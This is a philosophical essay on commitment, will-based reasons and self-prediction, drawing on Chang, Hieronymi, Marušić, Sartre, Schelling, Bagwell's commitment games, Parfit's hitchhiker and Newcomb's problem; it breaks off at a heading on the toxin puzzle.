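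Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) reaches this account by eliminating alternatives. In the paper's example, a woman is casually dating Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan. She thinks emptying it is the nurses' job. After she commits to him, she sees the full bedpan as a reason to empty it herself. Chang doubts that the change is a new belief in the special value of the relationship, because an exact double of the woman, with the same evidence, could rationally decide not to commit. The change isn't a new desire either, because people can decide to commit but can't decide to want something, and an unhappy wife can stay committed to a husband she has no wish to be with. It also isn't an intention, because intending to cut off your thumb at noon doesn't give you a reason to do it. Chang concludes that the woman has *willed* Harry's needs to be reasons for her. As with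 any argument by elimination, there could be an alternative that Chang left out.

Chang says that people can create will-based reasons only when their given reasons have "run out". This happens when neither option has more support and the two aren't equally supported, but also when one option has more support and there is no fact about how much more. In Chang's example, Harry needs a kidney, and the woman who could give him one is a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine. The operation would damage her work, so her given reasons favour keeping her kidney. If she commits to Harry, his need counts for more than it did, but this can't change which option her reasons favour.

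Instead of committing, Ana could *drift* into law because it is safe or would please her parents, without putting her will behind any feature of the career. Chang thinks this is rational too, since Ana would not be acting against her given reasons. But Chang thinks that people shape who they are by committing. In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) uses will-based reasons to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving.

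A drifting lawyer and a committed one may work the same hours on the same cases, so a forecaster can correctly predict that Ana will become a lawyer without predicting that she will commit to the law. People can also commit without noticing, as when someone realises after several years that all her long-term plans include her partner.

Ana can also undo a commitment by ceasing to will it, though by then she may have made promises or led others to rely on her. Other philosophers want commitments to be more stable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gary Chartier defines a commitment as a resolution, plan, decision or choice that the person treats as not simply alterable at will.

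Chang cites Cheshire Calhoun's article "What Good Is Commitment?" (2009) for the view that people can live well without commitments that take the form of promises. Chang is inclined to agree, but suspects, without arguing for it, that internal commitments matter more to a good life. Someone could doubt that a good life requires internal commitments either, since a person might take up jobs and friendships provisionally, enjoy them, and leave when they no longer suit her. Chang can't call this person irrational, because she accepts that drifting is rational. Chang would have to show that the person is missing something by never having created reasons of her own.

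### A forecast that Ana will commit

Suppose the two careers are on a par for Ana in March, and a very reliable forecaster says that she will commit to philosophy in June. We can ask whether she already has more reason to choose philosophy. There are at least three possible answers:

- The forecast reveals a reason that she already has.
- The fact that she *would* commit gives her a reason, whether or not she ever does.
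- She has no such reason until she commits.

In many ordinary cases, a forecast reveals an existing reason. The forecaster may have noticed that Ana reads philosophy on holiday and is bored by contracts. In Enoch's terms, the forecast gives her a reason only epistemically. But if so, philosophy was probably the better career for her all along, and it was never on a par with law. Chang can accept this in some cases, but if it were true in all of them, commitments would have no hard choices left to settle.

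This answer will appeal to people who think that all reasons are given, but they have to explain the case of Ana's double. Suppose the double is in the same position in March, and the forecaster correctly predicts that she will commit to law. If forecasts of commitments always reveal reasons, the two forecasts reveal opposite reasons, although the women seem to have the same ones. A defender could say that the forecaster must have found some difference between them, perhaps a desire. But the difference might be that Ana will happen to hear a wonderful lecture in May, and her double will miss the bus and not hear it. That could explain why they commit differently without showing that either career was better for either of them in March.

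The view that a hypothetical commitment is enough would be a much bigger problem for Chang. If Ana only had to be *disposed* to commit, she would have a will-based reason without having willed anything. Someone who drifted into law but would have committed to it under the right conditions would have the same reasons as someone who did commit. As with substituted judgment, the answer would also depend on which conditions we chose, since Ana might commit to philosophy after a lively seminar but to law after lunch with a friend who is deep in debt.

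A philosopher who rejects will-based reasons could still propose that people have a reason to pursue any career they would commit to. But he would face the same problem about conditions, and would have to explain why a disposition should matter before anyone acts on it. Enoch's idea of nonalienation doesn't seem to help, because it protects the deep commitments that people already have, and we are supposing that in March Ana has no such commitment to either career.

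Chang's theory fits best with the answer that Ana has no such reason until she commits. The excitement of philosophy becomes a will-based reason only when she wills it to be one, and in March she hasn't yet done that. The forecast may give her other reasons in the meantime. If a law school requires a non-refundable £500 deposit by April, she has a good reason not to pay it. But this is a reason to save £500, and it doesn't make philosophy the better career.

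This answer raises a problem for Chang too. She accepts that if Ana gets the reason only by committing, it can't be what leads her to commit. Chang thinks people can have given reasons to create will-based reasons, such as wanting more control over their lives than a coin toss would give them, but that no reason guides *which* one they create. That may make Ana's decision look arbitrary, especially if the forecaster can predict it from her upbringing and her moods. Chang says that the freedom she means doesn't require people to be the first causes of what they do, so an accurate prediction need not undermine it. But she still has to explain why a decision that no reason guides should express who Ana is, when a passing mood might have produced it.

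Many of Chang's opponents can also say that Ana has no new reason until she commits. Perhaps committing gives her one by triggering a principle, as promising does on the usual view. Chang argues that this can't be right, because someone who commits is trying to create a reason, and it would be very odd if she got one through a principle that applies because she attempted the impossible. But even if Chang is wrong, the principle applies only to people who have committed. Others may think that commitments matter only through their effects, such as Harry coming to rely on the woman who has committed to him. Those effects also normally have to occur for the commitment to matter.

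A commitment between partners makes the difference easier to see. Chang imagines a romantic film in which Jill won't commit to Jack until he commits to her. She wants him to resolve that she is the one. A promise to cherish her would sound hollow, even if he made it as sincerely as he might promise to meet her for lunch. If a forecaster tells her that Jack will make that resolution next month, she may sensibly cancel her flight to the Amazon. But he hasn't made it yet, and she may not want to be treated as his partner just because he will.

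### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who could leave to join the Free French or stay with his mother, who had lost a son in the war. Chang takes Sartre to hold that the student has no reasons or values to guide him before he chooses. His options would then be incomparable, and he could not choose between them *as a rational agent*.

Chang's own theory seems to describe his situation better. He is torn because his mother's grief and his country's defeat both matter, whatever he decides. If they mattered only because he chose to care about them, he could end his difficulty by ceasing to care about one. His options also seem to be on a par. If the Free French offered him a slightly better posting, joining them would be a little more attractive, but he would hardly regard the matter as settled. On Chang's view, he can commit to his mother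 and so create a further reason to stay. He couldn't make it right to join the occupying army by committing to it, because his given reasons would rule it out.

Sartre also doubted that the student could decide by asking how strongly he felt, since only by staying would he establish that he loved his mother enough to stay. If so, a forecaster could correctly predict that he would stay without detecting a love already strong enough to justify staying. Sartre was probably too sceptical, since years spent looking after his mother would be good evidence of how much the student loved her. But he may be right that some of the devotion the student would later cite as his reason for staying would come from having stayed.

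### Reasons out of nothing

The best-known objection to reasons of this kind is *bootstrapping*. It seems too easy for people to justify an action just by deciding to do it. Sun quotes Broome's version in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*: "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" Broome imagines someone who has no reason for or against an act and happens to decide on it. If decisions were reasons, the balance of reasons would now favour the act, so she ought to do it, which he finds implausible.

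Chang's requirement that given reasons run out prevents the worst abuses. If philosophy is clearly the better career for Ana, she can't make law the better choice by willing it. But the requirement doesn't help with Broome's example, in which nothing favoured either course. There, a commitment that created a reason would give us more reason to take one course than the other, which is what Broome objects to. Chang can reply that Broome is right about ordinary decisions and intentions but that commitments are different. She adds that without the power to create reasons, we would be "slaves to our reasons", able only to discover them and obey, but this only makes the power sound attractive and doesn't show that we have it.

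Some philosophers think that people who commit themselves only have to be *consistent*. On this view, rationality requires Ana either to take the necessary steps towards her goal or to give it up. This would explain why it is odd for her to commit to philosophy and then apply only to law firms, even if her commitment gives her no new reason. The view is close to Chang's in practice, since Chang lets Ana withdraw her commitment at any time. The main difference is that reasons have weight and can add up, whereas people either satisfy a requirement or violate it. In the kidney example, Chang thinks that Harry's need counts for more after the researcher commits to him, even though she should still refuse. A requirement of consistency can't explain that, but it's hard to say what would show that his need has gained weight.

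Sun gives resolutions a wider role than Chang gives commitments. She thinks they work much like promises, and points out that nobody worries about bootstrapping with promises. Suppose a writer has good reason to finish a manuscript but resolves to watch television. Sun says the writer now has a reason to watch television, but one too weak to make doing so rational. Changed circumstances can also cancel a resolution. If a donkey resolves to eat the bale of hay on its right and the wind blows the bale away, the donkey no longer has a reason to go right. These answers are sensible, but a private resolution, unlike a promise, gives nobody else a claim, which may be why it seems more suspicious. *Resolutions provide reasons* (2021) defends a different proposal, that resolutions provide second-order reasons, and argues that this avoids the bootstrapping objections.

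### Commitments to bad ends

If people could create reasons by willing them, a gangster might justify shooting a rival in the kneecaps. G. A. Cohen raised this problem for Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant in tracing all practical reasons to the will. Chang mostly avoids this problem because she thinks given reasons come first. The gangster has most given reason not to shoot, and no act of will can change that. She concedes that he may have *more* reason to shoot than if he had never committed himself, and thinks this is as it should be.

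Some of Chang's other examples make this concession harder to accept. She suggests that a woman who has committed to a violent husband has somewhat less reason to leave him than she would have had otherwise, though she should still leave. Chang thinks this may help explain why some women find it so difficult to go. But the woman's attachment to him could explain the difficulty, even if her commitment gives her no reason to stay. Sun describes a similar dispute about immoral promises. Raz thinks they create real obligations, so someone who makes one will act wrongly whether she keeps it or breaks it, while Holly Smith denies that they give people any reason to act immorally.

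### If careers are never on a par

Chang's theory of commitment could survive in a modified form if hard choices involve incomparable options. People would then create a reason by committing when their options can't be compared. In 2013 Chang counted incomparability as one way given reasons could run out, though she already suspected that only parity lets the will create reasons.

If hard choices are only cases of vagueness, a commitment might instead settle what Ana will count as a better career. She might decide to value intellectual excitement at £25,000 a year, which is more than the £20,000 she would give up by not becoming a lawyer. The forecaster might know in March that Ana will settle on that figure in June. But on the vagueness view, £12,000 is equally acceptable in March, and it would make law the better career. Ana can learn from the forecast which figure she will adopt, but this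 gives her no reason to think that figure was right before she adopted it.

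## Forecasting your own decision and making it

If a reliable forecaster tells Ana in March that she will commit to philosophy in June, she knows what she will decide, but she hasn't decided yet. She still has to think about what philosophy and law offer her, and she can't learn that from the forecaster's success rate.

### What will I do, and what shall I do?

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes these two questions by the reasons that bear on them. A tennis player might predict that she will lose a match because her opponent has a better serve, which is evidence that she will lose. Or she might decide to lose because someone has offered her a bribe, which she takes as a reason to lose. Either way she expects to lose. But while she can ask whether any player will lose, she can ask whether *to* lose only about herself.

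The distinction owes much to Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man buys margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought, and the detective's is in what he wrote. A decision is like the shopper's list, and a prediction is like the detective's. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, similarly distinguishes theoretical from deliberative questions. A person answers "What was I about to do?" by discovering an intention she already had, but she answers "What am I going to do now?" by making up her mind.

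Philosophers influenced by Kant often say that we predict from one standpoint and decide from another. Some infer that nobody can do both at once, so a person who is deciding must treat her future as open. A related thesis in decision theory is that people can't rationally assign probabilities to their own options while choosing between them. Alan Hájek rejects it in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Vavova's reply to him describes a broader version, on which it isn't rational, while deliberating, to consider *any* evidence about what you are likely to do.

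Hieronymi thinks that people can be certain of a decision and still have to make it. Suppose your best friend is sure you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment enough to say, "Yes, I know I will." But it is a big decision, and you don't yet see the reasons for it as she expects you to. When you come to see them, you can still remember her prediction, and you will probably think that she knows you well. It matters that you are relying on her word, because if you had predicted your decision by going through the reasons yourself, you might have made it in the process.

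According to Hieronymi, people find this puzzling because they confuse what is certain with what doesn't depend on them. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever he does. It would be pointless for him to decide whether to develop it, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption, by contrast, is certain only because you will decide on it, so it would be a mistake to just wait for it to happen.

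She also imagines paying neuroscientists to make her decide, through a chip in her brain, to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she changes her mind and settles on the couch, still confident that the neuroscientists will succeed. At 7:30 she thinks "fine" and goes. Even they still need her to decide, because if they merely moved her legs, she wouldn't be going for a walk intentionally.

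Some people who are thinking about adoption and say "I know I will" may have already decided without admitting it. This is less plausible of Ana in March, who finds neither career better and knows which one she'll choose only because the forecaster has told her.

### Promising against the evidence

In these examples, people expect to do what they think they should. It is harder to know what to believe when the evidence suggests that you will fail. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes someone who is about to promise to spend her life with her spouse. She knows the divorce rates and has no special reason to think that her marriage will do better than others. Her wedding photographer has the same evidence and shouldn't believe that the marriage will last. Marušić asks whether *she* should, given two principles that both seem true:

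- The Evidentialist Principle: if we have evidence that something is likely to be false, we shouldn't believe it.
- The Sincerity Condition: a promise is sincere only if the person making it believes that she will keep it.

"Likely" doesn't have to mean more likely than not. If a train has a 66% chance of being on time, Marušić thinks a passenger who simply believes it will be on time goes against the evidence. So the bride seems irrational if she believes she will stay and insincere if she doesn't.

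He defends the Sincerity Condition by pointing out that "I promise to stay" is equivalent to "I will stay, I promise", which includes an assertion that the speaker will stay. Owens might disagree, since he thinks that people can promise without communicating any intention to perform. But few people would be happy to marry someone who took on an obligation to stay without communicating any intention to do so.

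Marušić told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, that it rings hollow for the bride to say "I promise to try to be faithful to you". A late train can prevent someone from keeping an appointment, but nothing can prevent the bride from being faithful, so she will fail only if she stops trying. Anscombe held that people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. For example, someone who decides to have an espresso doesn't need to check how often he has ordered one before. But Marušić thinks that evidence of likely failure defeats this kind of knowledge, so the bride may not know that she will stay even if she has decided to. Similarly, someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations may not know that her answer is right, even if she has made none this time.

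His own solution is to reject the Evidentialist Principle for actions that are *up to us*. An action is up to us if, in every relevant case in which we fail to do it, we fail because we stop trying. Quitting smoking is up to us, but getting into Yale Law School isn't. A lasting marriage also depends on the other person, but Marušić thinks that a couple exchanging vows can each set aside the possibility that the other will leave. If staying is up to the bride, she can settle whether she will stay by deciding to, in light of what makes staying worthwhile. If it is rational for her to make the promise, it is also rational for her to believe that she will keep it. The photographer can't settle the question by deciding, so he has to go by the divorce rates. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) says, a little more cautiously, that practical reasons *partly* determine what it is rational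 for her to believe.

Marušić doesn't want someone deciding whether to marry to ignore the divorce rates. A runner might have an 80% chance of winning a place in a marathon by lottery, and an 80% chance of running it if she gets a place. Her overall chance of running is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. She has to make her decision conditional on getting a place, but it would be absurd to decide to run on the condition that she runs. He thinks she should treat the risk of giving up as a sign of how difficult the marathon will be, and train hard, but not use it to predict what she will do.

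It is doubtful that someone making a decision can consider how difficult an action is without considering her chance of failure, because Marušić (2012) defined a difficult action as one that a person is likely to fail to do. He could instead define difficult actions as those that take a lot of effort. But then a gambler who is willing to make the effort might see no need to hand his bank cards to his wife. He should hand them over because he will probably gamble if he doesn't.

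### Evidentialist replies

In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) argue that responsible people don't promise to do something when they see a significant chance that they won't, because they would be inviting someone to rely on them. They promise to try instead. In one example, a piano teacher tells his student to promise to practise three hours a day until a recital. Practising is up to her, but D'Cruz and Kalef think she can reasonably promise only to try, since she has limited willpower and other things to do.

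D'Cruz and Kalef accept that a promise to try may not be enough between lovers. Marušić imagines a woman wondering whether to promise to wait for her partner, who is going to war. D'Cruz and Kalef say that she may have evidence that she is different from the people who break such promises, such as a good plan for staying faithful. In that case her promise doesn't go against the evidence, but otherwise it is irresponsible. *The Promising Puzzle* similarly holds that it is wrong to promise against the evidence, but that our evidence often supports believing we will keep a promise even when many others have failed to.

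This standard is reasonable but easy to abuse, because most couples probably think they are unusual. D'Cruz and Kalef warn about such wishful thinking. Marušić could also reply that the groom usually knows the divorce rates, so the bride isn't hiding anything from him. That makes her promise less irresponsible, but it doesn't show that her belief is rational.

D'Cruz and Kalef allow people more freedom when they are only *deciding*. If the woman decides to wait without promising anything, she usually doesn't need to be as careful about the odds, and she may do better not to dwell on them. Rioux argues in *Hope* that people can seriously decide to do something without believing they will succeed. Her example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise but has decided to run a marathon. Betsy tries different training plans and hires an expensive coach. She believes neither that she will run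 it nor that she won't, but she hopes to, and her hope helps her look for ways to do it.

Betsy does seem serious, which is a problem for Marušić and Schwenkler. In *Intending is Believing*, they hold that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. They would have to say that Betsy doesn't really intend to run. But hope solves less of the problem for promises, because "I hope to be faithful to you" is an even weaker vow than "I promise to try".

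### Sartre's gambler

In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who fears ruining himself and disappointing his family, and resolves to stop. The next day he approaches the table and, in a passage that Sun quotes, "suddenly sees all his resolutions melt away". He thought he had put a barrier between himself and the game, but he finds only "a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling".

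Suppose he had only predicted on Monday that he wouldn't gamble on Tuesday. If he then gambled, his prediction would be wrong, like the detective's list. But if he resolved not to gamble, and then gambles when nothing has changed except that he is now tempted, the mistake seems to lie in what he does on Tuesday.

This mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. He isn't acting against his judgment, because temptation has changed his judgment. Some philosophers point out that people who abandon their resolutions can't carry out long-term plans. Sun replies that one night's gambling needn't ruin such a plan, yet he seems irrational that night. On her view of resolutions, his mistake at the table is that he fails to respond to a reason he gave himself on Monday. She compares him to a friend who does yoga at six in the morning, when she is too tired to appreciate the benefits, and explains that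 she told herself last night that she would. It would be odd for the friend to explain instead that she *predicted* last night that she would.

Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't reconsider a resolution because of the circumstances they made it to avoid. The gambler knew on Monday that the table would tempt him, so the temptation is no reason to reconsider. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) thinks that commitment involves a kind of self-trust, and considers how a still later self would look back on both the decision and the action. On Wednesday, the gambler will probably wish he had trusted Monday's judgment over Tuesday's.

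Even if the gambler's resolution gave him a reason, he still has to act on it when the time comes. As Hieronymi reads Sartre, the gambler wanted his decision to be like a prediction, settling the future without further effort from him. He would make the opposite mistake if he said that he was bound to play and so had nothing to decide, pretending that a prediction settled the matter. Sartre calls both mistakes bad faith, which Moran describes as switching between the two perspectives on oneself to avoid the demands of either.

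It isn't always bad faith to plan around your own weakness. Hieronymi mentions Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, who should write a book review but knows he would never finish it, so he had better decline the invitation. She also discusses two cases from Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one, he reveals a friend's secret now because he will let it slip eventually and may as well impress the popular crowd. In the other, he reveals it now because he would otherwise do so later, when it would hurt his friend more. White thinks that only the first Pierre reasons badly, because he treats his own disloyalty as an opportunity. Both Pierres rely on the same prediction, so relying on it can't be the first one's mistake.

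### Showing Ana her forecast

Suppose the forecaster now shows Ana its forecast of whether she will enrol on a philosophy degree in June, an outcome we can check. She might defy the forecast, defer to it or decide afresh.

If Ana is determined to defy any forecast she sees, no forecast she sees can be right. If the forecast is that she will enrol, she won't, and if it is that she won't, she will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, says that most of us would think nothing prevents a person from carrying out such a policy. But this doesn't require any special freedom, since an engineer could build a box that flashes red when someone types in "green" and green when someone types in "red". Nor does it show that Ana is unpredictable, because the forecaster may know exactly how she will react and can put the correct forecast in a sealed envelope. Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox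 of Predictability*, concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a stronger claim, that even full information about a free agent won't always allow us to predict her choice. Ana's defiance doesn't support that claim, since the sealed forecast can be right.

The forecaster may do better by giving a probability. Let *p* be the probability that Ana sees, and *f*(*p*) the chance that she enrols after seeing it. The forecast stays accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. For example, suppose Ana is slightly contrary, so *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster tells her 80%, her chance of enrolling is 50%. If it tells her 60%, her chance is 0.9 − 0.3, or 60%, and the forecast is accurate.

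If small changes in the forecast make only small changes in her response, at least one figure will match her chance of enrolling after she sees it. Her chance can't be below 0% when she sees 0%, or above 100% when she sees 100%, so it must equal the figure she sees at one of those ends or somewhere in between. Someone who always defies the forecast has no such figure because her response jumps from one extreme to the other.

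| How Ana responds | Her chance of enrolling if she sees *p* | Forecasts that stay accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Decides afresh | 80%, whatever *p* is | 80% |
| Is slightly contrary | 0.9 − 0.5*p* | 60% |
| Always defies | 100% if *p* is below 50%, otherwise 0% | None |
| Always defers | 0% if *p* is below 50%, otherwise 100% | 0% and 100% |

The last row shows why the forecaster's record may be less impressive than it looks. If Ana always defers, the forecaster will be right whether it tells her that she will certainly enrol or that she certainly won't. Its accuracy is then no evidence that it has understood anything about her, and it has in effect chosen her degree. Defying it doesn't make her much more independent, because if she turns down philosophy only to prove the forecaster wrong, the forecast still determines what she does.

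If she decides afresh, the forecaster can show her the same figure it would have written down in private. She can decide afresh without ignoring the forecast. She might wonder what the forecaster noticed about her, and realise that she reads mostly philosophy. But she would then be choosing philosophy because she enjoys it.

### Has she committed, or only learned something?

Suppose Ana thinks the forecast settles the matter. She tells her parents that she is apparently going to be a philosopher, and she cancels her interview at a law firm. She has learned something and planned around it, but she hasn't yet committed to philosophy. If she enrols in June, she will have decided to enrol, and it would be bad faith to say that the forecaster decided for her. But she might still only be drifting, in Chang's sense.

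The original forecast was that Ana would *commit* to philosophy. If she merely goes along with the forecast, she will become a philosophy student, but the forecast will be wrong. So a forecaster can make a prediction about her behaviour come true by getting her to defer to it, but that isn't enough to make a prediction about her commitment come true.

Ana could also treat the forecast as a reason to commit. She might think that, since she is going to end up in philosophy anyway, she may as well commit to it now. Hieronymi's walker could similarly set off early because the scientists are going to make her walk and she would rather not wait. This is an unusual reason to commit to a career, but if Ana acts on it, she has made an actual commitment.

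These cases differ in what Ana should do if the forecaster calls in July to say that it mixed up her file with someone else's. If she had only accepted the forecast, she no longer has grounds for thinking that she will be a philosopher, and she has to start deciding. If she committed because she loves philosophy, the call gives her no reason to reconsider. If she committed because the outcome seemed inevitable, she has lost her reason and may want to reconsider, but she would be reconsidering a commitment that she had really made.

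## Commitments that pay because others foresee them

Ana's forecaster showed her a forecast and left the decision to her. Other people can also use forecasts of her actions to decide how to treat her. She may then benefit from being bound to do something, but it isn't obvious whether the benefit comes from having bound herself or only from being predictable.

### Giving up options to gain an advantage

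The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can win a negotiation by making themselves unable to give way. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller sees this, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

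The bet changes what the buyer would do, but it gets him the lower price only by changing what the seller expects. If she hasn't heard about the bet, she may hold out for $19,000, and he will have to walk away from a house he wanted. Schelling calls such a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. A convincing forgery would work as well as a real bet, and the buyer could still pay $19,000 if the seller refused to go lower. Schelling's reason for making a real bet is that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one.

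Even a visible commitment can fail. The seller might pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Or, if the two are negotiating by post, the buyer may commit to paying at most $16,000 on the same day that the seller commits to accepting at least $19,000, and then there is no sale.

A promise may also need something to make it believable. Schelling notes that corporations need their legal right to be sued in order to borrow money. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will inform on him. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to trust him. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

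In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice by affecting her expectations of how the mover will behave. He adds that someone who already has the right incentives wins without making a move. For example, a buying agent whose employers have forbidden him to pay more than $16,000 doesn't need to bet that he won't, as long as the seller knows about his instructions. His advantage depends on the seller believing that he won't pay more, and binding himself with a bet is only one way to convince her.

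Being bound may be worth nothing extra if nobody else can tell. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless*, models a company that borrows from an investor and loses only its existing assets if it defaults. The investor lends more at a higher interest rate if he expects the company to pay. By Li's formulas, a company known to have $750,000 in assets can credibly offer 50% interest and gains $250,000, while a company known to have $240,000 can credibly offer only 20% and gains $160,000. If the investor can't tell which company he is dealing with, both gain $160,000, even though the richer one is less tempted to default. This result relies on a standard assumption about how the investor interprets unexpected offers.

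### Commitments that others see imperfectly

In practice, people often have only imperfect evidence of what someone has committed to. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error can destroy the advantage of committing first. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
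|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so she also chooses C, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees his choice, he should choose S, because her best response is then S and he gets 5.

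Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that he will choose S, she will dismiss any report of C as a mistake and choose S anyway. But then he can choose C without affecting what she does, and get 6. So she can't reasonably be certain that he will choose S. If neither randomises, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own) is for both to choose C. The leader loses his advantage because his choice can't change what she expects him to do.

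*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) gives the conditions for this result. There must be finitely many choices and reports, and any report that is possible after one choice must be possible after every other choice. If errors could only be small, the follower couldn't dismiss as an error a report very different from what she expected.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. In his example, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or false, because 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01, so the follower can't just dismiss it. She answers a report of S with S, and a report of C with S about 49% of the time. The leader averages about 4.99, almost as much as if she could see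 his choice perfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that the example has an equilibrium of this kind as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, in all but special cases, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives small errors in observation. But *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking is enough to make the leader's payoff the same as if nobody could observe him, because a follower who is already sure what the leader has done won't pay to check.

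Real followers seem to be less suspicious. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 students in Berlin play a similar game for money, with reports that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Each group had 20 leaders, who met a new follower in each of five rounds. In the last round, 14 leaders chose S with perfect reports, 19 with 99% accuracy and 14 with 90%. With 90% accuracy, only 7 had chosen S in the first round, so leaders seem to have learned that committing was profitable. Across all the games with unreliable reports, followers who received a report of S answered with C only 16 times in 212. They mostly trusted the reports, which gave the leaders a reason to commit.

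### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around is a stranger. The man promises her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is also unable to lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

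Yudkowsky gives a later version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, where the traveller and the driver are both perfectly selfish and the driver is an expert at reading faces. The driver asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will give her $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town.

Let *V* be the value of the rescue to the traveller and *c* the cost of paying. Suppose the driver correctly predicts whether he will pay with probability *p*, whichever he is going to do, and rescues him only if she predicts that he will. If we count being left in the desert as 0, his average payoff is:

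- *p*(*V* − *c*) if he is disposed to pay, because she rescues him when she is right
- (1 − *p*)*V* if he is disposed to refuse, because she rescues him only when she is wrong

Being disposed to pay is better if *p*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*. Rearranging gives *p*(2*V* − *c*) > *V*, or *p* > *V*/(2*V* − *c*). If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, the probability that the driver is right only has to exceed about 0.50025.

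| Chance that the driver is right | Average if disposed to pay | Average if disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 51% | $509,490 | $490,000 |
| 75% | $749,250 | $250,000 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |

The threshold is so low because the payment is tiny compared with the value of being rescued. If the driver demanded $500,000, she would have to be right about 67% of the time. She must also be able to tell the two kinds of traveller apart. If 99 travellers in 100 would pay and she rescues everybody, her predictions are right 99% of the time, but the travellers who refuse to pay do best.

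The calculation doesn't include a promise. If the driver foresees that the traveller will pay out of habit or gratitude, she will rescue him even if he has promised nothing. Parfit's traveller does promise to pay, but this doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver asks for something close to a promise, but uses the answer only as evidence of what the traveller will do.

A promise could still make him more likely to pay, as it seemed to for the players in Vanberg's experiment. If he would pay only because he had promised, the driver would need his promise before she could correctly predict that he would pay. The promise would also give her a right to the money, which she can't get by reading his face.

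### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of precommitment

In Newcomb's problem, the person being predicted doesn't have to say anything. A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she can take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only the opaque box average *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both boxes average (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So one-boxers do better on average if *p* is above 0.5005. But whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gets a person $1,000 more than taking only that one. Causal decision theorists say to take both, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theorists say to take only the opaque box, because that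 is strong evidence that the million is there.

Schwarz says in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that it is uncontroversial that, before the prediction, someone who knows what is coming should commit herself to taking one box if she can, because the predictor would then probably put the million there.

Chris_Leong's *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes two ways she might be committed. *Formal* precommitment is a visible act, such as announcing her plan or handing over a deposit she loses if she takes both boxes. *Effective* precommitment requires no such act. If the universe is deterministic, her present state and surroundings already settle what she will do, and someone who knew enough about them could predict it. On this view, formal precommitments are just easier to predict.

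This is a reasonable account of what gets her the million, since the predictor acts only on what it foresees. A formal precommitment can fail where an effective one succeeds. If her deposit is only $500, she can take both boxes, lose the deposit and still come out $500 ahead, so a good predictor may well leave the opaque box empty. But it will put the million there without any deposit if she is the kind of person who will take one box.

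But effective precommitment is much weaker than what people usually mean by commitment. In a deterministic universe, Ben is effectively precommitted to everything he will do, including sleeping through his alarm on Friday. He hasn't resolved to oversleep, he has no obligation to, and he would be glad if someone woke him.

### The toxin puzzle

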